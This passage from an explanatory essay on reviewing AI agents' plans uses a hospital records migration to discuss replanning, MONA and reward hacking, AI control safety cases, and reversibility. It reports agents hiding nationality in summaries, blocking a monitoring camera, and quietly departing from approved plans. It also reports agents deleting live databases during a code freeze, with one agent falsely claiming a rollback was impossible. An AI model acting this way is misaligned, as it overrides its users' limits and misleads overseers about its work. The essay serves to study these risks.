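| Reviewers do worse on plans, but catch up when the plan states what is true after each step | The main difficulty is keeping track of the state, and planners should write it out |
| Reviewers do worse on plans only when each reads a single part | Splitting hides clashes, and one reviewer should read the whole plan |
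| Reviewers do worse on plans mainly when debaters know there is a flaw but can't find it | Plans are a harder version of the obfuscated-arguments problem |
| Reviewers do worse on plans mainly when no debater suspected the side effect | Plans pose a different problem, and inspecting or testing the system should help more than further debate |

Several of these could be true at once, so the researchers would have to report each kind of flaw separately. Flaws that researchers plant are probably easier to spot than flaws that a model has learned to get past reviewers. A second round could reward a planner for winning approval, as Kenton and colleagues rewarded Alice, and then run every approved plan to see how many fail. The copy should also use real hospital software where possible, because a simulation written for the experiment would include only the side effects its programmers had thought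 of.

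## Executed plans: what carrying out a step teaches the reviewer

A hospital can test a plan without a copy of its records system by carrying out part of the plan and looking at the result. This works even if the reviewers never understood the reasoning. If a ward switches to the new system and a pharmacist sees 50 milligrams where the old record has 5, the hospital has found the one bad conversion rule that neither Alice nor Bob could locate among the 4,096.

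### Starting with one ward

The hospital could copy Ward 6's records and switch only that ward on Saturday morning, while the other nineteen stay on the old system.

1. On Thursday, the planner writes down what it expects by noon on Saturday. For example, at least 95% of orders will reach the pharmacy within ten minutes, and every converted dose will match the old record.
2. The managers choose a stopping rule at the same time. If fewer than 90% of orders arrive in time, or if a single dose is wrong, Ward 6 goes back to the old system.
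3. Staff measure both things during the morning.
4. The planner revises the remaining steps to fit the results, and the reviewers read what has changed.
5. The hospital switches three more wards and then the rest, with new predictions each time.

The planner has to write its predictions first because it could explain almost any result afterwards. Choosing the stopping rule on Thursday also helps, since people who have worked all night may be reluctant to stop on Saturday.

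Shakey's execution monitor compared results with the plan in a similar way. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for software developers, describes the equivalent for language models. After each action, the agent calls the model again, and the model's output determines whether the agent continues with the plan, writes a new one or declares the task finished.

### Fixed plans and revised plans

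Several recent experiments compare agents that revise their plans with agents that don't. In *AEROS* (2026), a robot had to align a wrapper, a step that failed 30% of the time. *ADM-Planner* (Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan, 2026) simulated a robot working among 14 containers while its surroundings changed. *GAVEL* (2026) gave long tasks to two small language models, and one version of the test reported any failures to the model so that it could plan again.

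| Study | Success with a fixed plan or an outdated record | Success with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| *AEROS* | 70% | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 62% | 100% |
| *GAVEL*, smaller model | 21.8% | 55.4% |
| *GAVEL*, larger model | 41.2% | 76.4% |

The fixed plan's 70% success rate in the wrapper task is what one would expect from a robot that never recovers from a failure. Replanning after every step took 4.4 steps on average instead of 3.7, and five calls to the planner instead of one. In *GAVEL*, success rose further, to 88.8% and 91.8%, when a program with its own model of the world repaired the simpler errors and returned only the rest. The gain from replanning was smaller in *GraphThink* (2026), where removing it lowered success rates by 8.18% and 8.90%.

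Agents that used websites gained much less. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that wrote a new plan at every step with agents that followed one plan throughout, using 158 tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. Counting every run, the replanning agents succeeded 2.1%, 2.8% and 3.7% of the time with three models, as calculated from the published figures. Agents with fixed plans written as a narrative succeeded 3.8%, 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. The replanning agents often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as finished too early. These are old models with very low success rates, and the agents with fixed plans also had some feedback, because they saw the current web page before each action.

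An agent can also wait to replan until something surprises it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its predictions. In one setting it replanned twice per episode and scored 1,533, while agents following three other rules replanned 43 to 169 times and scored between 1,480 and 1,510. In another setting it scored 337, while an agent that replanned on a fixed schedule scored 515. So waiting for a surprise avoids a lot of replanning, but the agent sometimes waits too long.

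### What a new plan does to the old review

Each revision also takes up reviewers' time. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 500 travel itineraries that a traveller had already accepted and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. A system that replanned the whole trip responded correctly in 97.0% of cases, and one that repaired the existing plan did so in 96.8%. But successful new plans kept only 65% of the accepted arrangements, compared with 93% for successful repairs. After a full replan, a reviewer who had checked the original trip would have to check about a third of it again.

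*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) therefore penalizes every change to a plan, because overseers may have approved the plan and other people may rely on it. As AI makes new plans almost effortless to write, that approval and reliance become the only reason to keep an old one. In Tewari's model, if n steps contain R pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between, the failure of a randomly chosen step means rechecking 1 + R/n steps on average. The hospital's original five steps form a single chain with ten such pairs, so the average is three. If twenty wards switched independently, there would be no such pairs and the average would be one.

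Agents may also depart from an approved plan without saying so. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that success on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92% when the software carrying out the plan matched the type of plan the agent had declared. If an agent ignores the approved plan and succeeds anyway, its success is not evidence that the reviewers were right to approve that plan. The hospital therefore needs to record what the agent did as well as how the ward fared.

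### What five successes are worth

Suppose the managers think their planner is as likely to be sound as unsound. A sound planner's predictions about single steps come true 95% of the time, and an unsound one's 60% of the time. The chance of five correct predictions in a row is 0.95^5, or 77%, for a sound planner and 0.60^5, or 7.8%, for an unsound one. Five correct predictions are therefore about ten times as likely from a sound planner, which raises the probability that this one is sound from 50% to 91%.

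| Results so far | Probability that the planner is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One success | 61% |
| Five successes | 91% |
| Five successes, then one failure | 55% |
| Ten successes | 99% |

One failure undoes most of the progress because an unsound planner is eight times as likely as a sound one to produce it. The managers can calculate this without following the planner's reasoning.

They do need predictions that an unsound planner would often get wrong. "The new system will start on Saturday" would come true for almost any planner, so it is little evidence about this one. The calculation also treats the five results as independent, but five predictions about the same ward on the same morning could all come true for one reason, such as an unusually quiet day.

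A planner that means to cause harm in the last step is a more serious problem. It has good reason to do the first five steps properly, so its early predictions also come true 95% of the time. Suppose the managers begin with a 50% chance that the planner is sound, 40% that it is careless and 10% that it is waiting to do harm. After five successes, these become 78%, 6% and 16%. The successes have made carelessness unlikely, but they have also raised the chance that the planner is waiting to do harm. More early successes would leave that chance near 17%, because such a planner does the early steps as well as a sound one.

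### What a trial can miss

Some effects of a step appear only after it can't be undone. If pharmacists stay signed in for three days after the login service stops, erasing the old machines on Sunday will seem harmless until Wednesday, when it will be too late to restore what the machines held.

Other effects happen immediately, but nobody measures them. The 500 changes that Sun and colleagues planted in working programs got past the existing tests, but each failed a new test written for it, so someone who knew what to measure could have found any of them easily. Similarly, Ward 6 could meet all its targets on Saturday while the laboratory's results went to the wrong place.

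Agents can also trust a false measurement. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 tasks that required software tools, then made some tools fail. Some failures were hidden, such as a stock count below zero, which has the right format but can't be true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when everything worked and about 6% when a tool returned wrong answers of this kind. A warning in its instructions raised that to 25–28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to 7–9%, and recovered to 34–43% with the warning. Newer models may do better, though Zhu and colleagues found that as models got larger, they improved far more slowly at coping with failures than at ordinary tasks.

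A small trial may also behave differently from the full plan. If Ward 6 uses 300 of the 4,096 conversion rules, there is only a 7% chance that the bad rule is among them. One ward puts little load on the new system, and that ward may get the attention of every technician in the building. Switching the wards in stages helps with the load, but if the system freezes at fifteen wards, the hospital will find out in the last and largest stage.

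The plan can change the measurement. Suppose nurses in the new system report errors on a six-screen form instead of the old single-page one. Reports will probably fall even if errors don't. A planner rewarded for a low number of reports might learn to choose the longer form.

### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not have wanted. AI systems usually learn to act through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. It can strengthen an action because of rewards that arrive many steps later, so the system can learn a strategy without anyone understanding why it earns a high reward.

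Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing that delayed credit with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In a state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest total of immediate reward r(s, a) and expected later rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest r(s, a) + A(s, a), where A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

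Under ordinary training, the system gets its reward for the six-screen form when the number of reports falls on Monday. Under MONA, it gets only the reward the managers give on Friday, and they have no reason to prefer a longer form. This works even if they don't suspect a trick. Farquhar and colleagues proved, for a simple causal model, that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. The system still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad step sound useful.

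They compared the two methods on three tasks, using language models for the first two and a small simulated grid for the third.

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | The model wrote tests that were too easy and programs that failed better tests | Lower measured scores, but programs that did better on the better tests |
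| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | The model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | The agent pushed in one box |

In one pair of loan applications, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical finances. The summary stressed the Welsh applicant's low debts and the English applicant's lack of spare income. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but these hints were too subtle for it to detect.

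Both methods used the same rewards for each step in the two language-model tasks. So judging every step isn't enough to prevent reward hacking if training also gives early steps credit for the final result. Hacking also returned under MONA when a separate, fixed model finished the loan task and the approval depended on how its decision scored. The first model learned to put hints in its summaries that the second model picked up.

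Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original researchers' data that a neural network on the camera task cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, there was still no cheating, but only 11.9% of runs went as intended. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because the training runs were very short and an agent that fails at most things has little opportunity to cheat.

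A system trained without credit for results won't learn excellent strategies that no overseer can recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who scored moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA can still do at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from the next state onwards. But they thought that missing out on unrecognised strategies outweighed the benefit for the systems of early 2025, and intended the method for much more capable ones.

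MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected test answers. The steps therefore have to be small enough for people to judge, and judging them raises the same difficulties as reviewing a plan in advance. Managers who see nothing wrong with copying on Friday and stopping entries on Saturday would reward the plan that loses the penicillin note, and under MONA the planner would not learn from the loss.

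The hospital can still use Saturday's results to stop the move, and a planner trained with MONA can see them when it chooses the next step. MONA only restricts rewarding the planner for those results. If managers later change what they approve because of Monday's figures, they may gradually restore some of the incentive to manipulate them.

### Testing an argument

Someone who thinks plans and arguments are alike can reply that arguments get feedback too. A physicist can swing a ball on a string instead of debating what it will do, and a mathematician can test a conjecture on a computer. An obfuscated argument does little harm if anyone can test its conclusion directly.

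These tests have some of the same limits. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who stopped after the first forty values would have wrongly believed that the formula always gives a prime, and the hospital might make the same mistake about its plan after forty good steps.

Plans and arguments can therefore both get feedback, so what matters is how soon a result arrives and whether it measures what people care about. Carrying out a plan produces some results along the way, whereas many arguments, such as those about factoring RSA-2048, have no practical test. But testing the formula at n = 40 changes nothing else in mathematics, while switching Ward 6 leaves the hospital running two systems. The reviewers then have to check the remaining steps against that new state before the next ward switches.

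## Executed plans: steps that cannot be undone

When a mathematician withdraws a mistaken lemma, others recheck the results that depended on it, and little else changes. But if the hospital erases its old records on Sunday and finds a fault in the copy on Monday, withdrawing its approval of the erasure won't bring the records back.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) describes the difference using two kinds of state. An AI agent's epistemic state is the information and beliefs it has built up, and software can always restore an earlier version by cutting the agent's text back to that point. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of those changes can be undone.

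### Undoing a step and making up for it

| Kind of step | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can undo it | A technician changes a setting, then changes it back | Some lost time |
| Staff can compensate for it | The hospital overcharges a patient, then sends a refund | The patient has gone without the money for a week |
| Staff can do neither | A technician erases the only copy of a record | The record is gone |

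Compensation is an old idea in database research. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the "saga", which breaks a long transaction into small ones and gives each an operation that offsets its effects. If the fourth transaction fails, the program can run the offsetting operations for the first three. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these operations can fail too. A refund, for example, may fail because the patient has closed the account.

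Whether a step counts as irreversible also depends on who would have to reverse it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a step irreversible if the software running the agent can't restore the earlier state on its own, as with sending an email or deleting a file from somebody else's server. *Revisable by Design* uses the word only when no compensating action exists or its cost is prohibitive. If a storage company will restore a deleted file on request, the deletion is irreversible by the first definition but not by the second.

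A series of steps can be irreversible even though each one looks reversible on its own. Suppose the hospital has three copies of its old records, and three technicians each plan to delete one to save space. Before any copy is deleted, a reviewer could truthfully say of each deletion that the hospital could reverse it by using another copy. After all three deletions, the hospital has no copy from which to restore the records. Whether a step is reversible therefore depends on the state of the system when the step is taken, and the last deletion is irreversible whichever copy it removes.

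Some steps also get harder to undo as time passes. If a ward goes back to the old system an hour after switching, staff have to re-enter an hour of orders. If it goes back on Monday evening, they have to re-enter three days of orders, and they will already have treated some patients using records that the old system lacks.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied when to delay an irreversible decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), the decision is whether to develop wild land whose value as wilderness is uncertain. If people may learn more about that value later, preserving the land has an extra benefit, because they can still develop it once they know more. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The extra benefit is called quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained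 by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose the hospital would gain £30,000 by erasing the old machines now, but there is a 10% chance that the new records have a hidden defect, which would cost £200,000 if the machines had been erased. Waiting a month costs £5,000 and reveals any defect. If there is one, the hospital keeps the old records.

| Choice | Result with no defect (90%) | Result with a defect (10%) | Expected value |
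|---|---|---|---|
| Erase now | £30,000 | −£170,000 | £10,000 |
| Wait a month, then decide | £25,000 | −£5,000 | £22,000 |

The information is worth £17,000, so the hospital should be willing to pay up to that much for the delay. This holds even if the hospital is indifferent to risk, because the table compares only averages. But it depends on the erasure being irreversible. If the hospital could repair the damage for £20,000, erasing now would be worth £28,000 on average and waiting would be a mistake.

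Waiting is also useful only if the hospital learns something from it. If a month's wait would reveal the defect less than 29% of the time, erasing now is better. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", where information arrives with time whatever people decide about the land. The pharmacy's logins don't fit that assumption, because they will keep working as long as the old machines are running. The hospital could watch those machines for a year without finding out that the pharmacy depends on them.

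The hospital would find out whether the machines are still needed by switching them off without erasing them. When pharmacists call to say they can't sign in, a technician can switch the machines back on. The hospital learns the same thing it would have learned by erasing them, but the interruption is short.

### When single mistakes are cheap

Many AI systems make large numbers of small decisions, so their developers can correct mistakes through further training. In 2021, Paul Christiano defined a "low-stakes" setting that makes this precise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, relies on his definition. Let r be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can retrain the system on the results. The setting is low-stakes if r × k is small compared with everything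 at stake. (The sketch writes r as ρ, but it has nothing to do with the ρ that measures stability.)

If the training objective is perfect, the system's total losses over T decisions exceed those of an aligned system by an amount proportional to r × k × √T. Suppose an agent sorts the hospital's letters, each mistake costs at most £20, and the delay is ten letters. Ignoring constants, the extra loss is £20,000 after 10,000 letters, or £2 per letter. After a million letters it is £200,000, or 20p per letter. The proof covers only simple training problems, but Christiano argued less formally that neural networks should behave similarly.

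The hospital erases its old records only once. If that is a mistake, there is no later erasure for the training to improve.

Christiano also warned that low stakes don't make a system safe if people can't understand what it is doing. Things could get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looked important. For example, a reviewer who saw nothing wrong with deleting one spare copy would not correct the agent for it.

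### A safety case that needs room for error

The safety case sketch describes an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. Its developers then reset the data centre. They use debate to evaluate every action, asking, for example, whether it is the right next action, and regularly retrain the agent on the results. They also hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passes all of them.

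The reset wipes out whatever the agent did inside the data centre, so most of its work is reversible. The remaining dangers are a false paper, malicious code hidden in the output, and the agent's escape.

The sketch allows for some errors, on the grounds that sabotaging the research would take a certain number of bad actions, Z, and the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. For example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, so that it takes ten bad actions on average. The chance of sabotage is less than one in a million if Z is 30, but 99.996% if Z is 1.

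Erasing the hospital's records is a case where one bad action is enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. The sketch acknowledges that two of its four key claims fail in such cases. The claim that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at its usual error rate fails by definition. The claim that the error rate will stay low after deployment also fails, because it depends on correcting the system after it makes mistakes. A system that behaved well in training but badly when the stakes were real could do its damage before anyone retrained it.

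The institute's researchers suggest applying similar training to candidate actions before the system carries them out. They think this might repair the claim about the error rate but would only partly repair the one about harm. They also note that research plans may be hard to defend with step-by-step arguments.

The sketch also mentions errors that are harmful only in combination, and its researchers were still working on a way to catch them. Resetting the data centre every 12 hours limits how long such errors can accumulate, but a hospital can't be reset.

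### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using an AI agent from the software company Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It did so during a freeze on changes, which Lemkin had tried to enforce with eleven warnings in capital letters. The app used the same database for development and for live data.

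The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr said that the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and that its false statement nearly prevented the recovery. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its restore feature and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

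Nine months later, another agent made the opposite mistake and treated a destructive step as contained. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. As Jacobs describes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It assumed this would affect only the test environment. The command took nine seconds and erased the live database along with its backups, which were on the same volume.

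Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent's access token was intended for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions, and that the cloud provider's system did not require confirmation. PocketOS had a backup, but it was three months out of date. Its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. This work compensated for the deletion but did not undo it, and Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the missing months.

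A reviewer who knew that PocketOS had backups might well have called the deletion reversible. Even a successful test of those backups would have been misleading if the volume still existed at the time. A useful test would restore the data while the original is unavailable.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

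These cases show that agents can mistake irreversible steps for reversible ones and vice versa, but not how often this happens. Most of the details come from the affected customers. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes a long explanation in which the PocketOS agent lists the rules it broke, but the agent wrote it after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

### Tools for undoing what agents do

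Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposal, provided they can undo it or limit the damage. Their software handles three kinds of action:

- For databases, it can hold a change open until the user accepts it, which guarantees a way back but slows the system down. It can also ask a language model to write a command that reverses the change, and test the command on a small stand-in database.
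- For files, it can use the version-control program Git, which tracks changes only inside a chosen directory.
- For requests to online services, it looks up the reverse request in a table or asks a model to write one, then records whether it worked.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that reverse requests written by a model are not guaranteed to work. They let the model be wrong "at most once" about each kind of request, which doesn't help if the first mistake destroys the hospital's records. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to requests whose reversals they have already approved. For actions with no undo, such as sending an email, GoEX limits which services the agent can use.

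Several later systems build on sagas or on saved copies of an agent's state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares some of them, including Planarian and ACRFence, while *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM. In *Cordon*, Dong (2026) instead delays outside effects until the software has checked the whole task.

| System | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Prepares offsetting actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure | A language model has to find the right offsetting actions |
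| Planarian | Saves the local state and records offsetting actions for remote changes | Those actions must exist and succeed |
| ACRFence | Records irreversible effects so that restoring an agent doesn't repeat them | Somebody must identify which effects are irreversible |
| Cordon | Holds back outside effects until it has checked the combined steps | A step that needs an outside reply can't wait for the final check |

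ACRFence addresses a problem that arises when an agent pays a supplier, crashes, and restarts from a copy saved before the payment. Restoring the copy erases the agent's record of the payment without reversing the payment itself, so the agent may pay again.

Cordon's check of the whole task is the closest of these to reviewing a plan. It could stop the hospital from deleting all three copies of its records if the check's rules required at least one copy to remain. Dong reports fewer failures involving irreversible effects, with modest delays.

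Such tools are still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The tools are also hard to evaluate with tests designed for other purposes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* could not use one benchmark to study side effects because the benchmark's tasks only read data.

### Reviewing irreversible steps hardest

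A reviewer with 40 hours for a plan of 100 steps can spend 24 minutes on each. If only five steps are irreversible, the reviewer could spend nearly eight hours on each of them. This seems a sensible use of time, but it makes a wrong label more dangerous, because an irreversible step marked as reversible will get almost no attention.

The planner has the most information about the steps, but it can get an easier review by calling them reversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead has policy writers classify each kind of action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and the agent needs explicit permission for non-compensable actions. However, policy writers can't know in advance which deletion will remove the last copy. *POLAR* calculates a graded score from recorded relationships between things and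 shows the likely side effects before the agent acts, but it misses those that depend on unrecorded relationships.

A safer default is to treat a step as irreversible until somebody has shown that they can undo it. The hospital could show this, for example, by restoring its records onto a spare server with the old machines switched off. Such tests take time, and the default would put more steps on the list for close review.

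The list would also include many steps that hardly matter. An agent might send 200 routine emails a day, and a reviewer who had to approve each one would probably stop reading them. A wrong dose in a patient's record, by contrast, is easy to correct, but correcting it doesn't undo the overdose if a nurse has already given it. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the steps most likely to cause serious, irreparable harm, even if the steps themselves are easy to reverse.

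Close review also causes delay. If the hospital's plan had ten irreversible steps in a row and review delayed each by a month, at a cost of £5,000 a month, the delays would cost £50,000. That could be worth paying if each review prevented a large enough loss, but it shouldn't be the general rule.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the old system has a security flaw, and an attacker who steals the records during the extra month would cause £200,000 of damage. No one can make stolen records private again. If the chance of a theft that month is above 6%, the expected loss exceeds the £12,000 advantage of waiting, so the hospital should erase the machines now.
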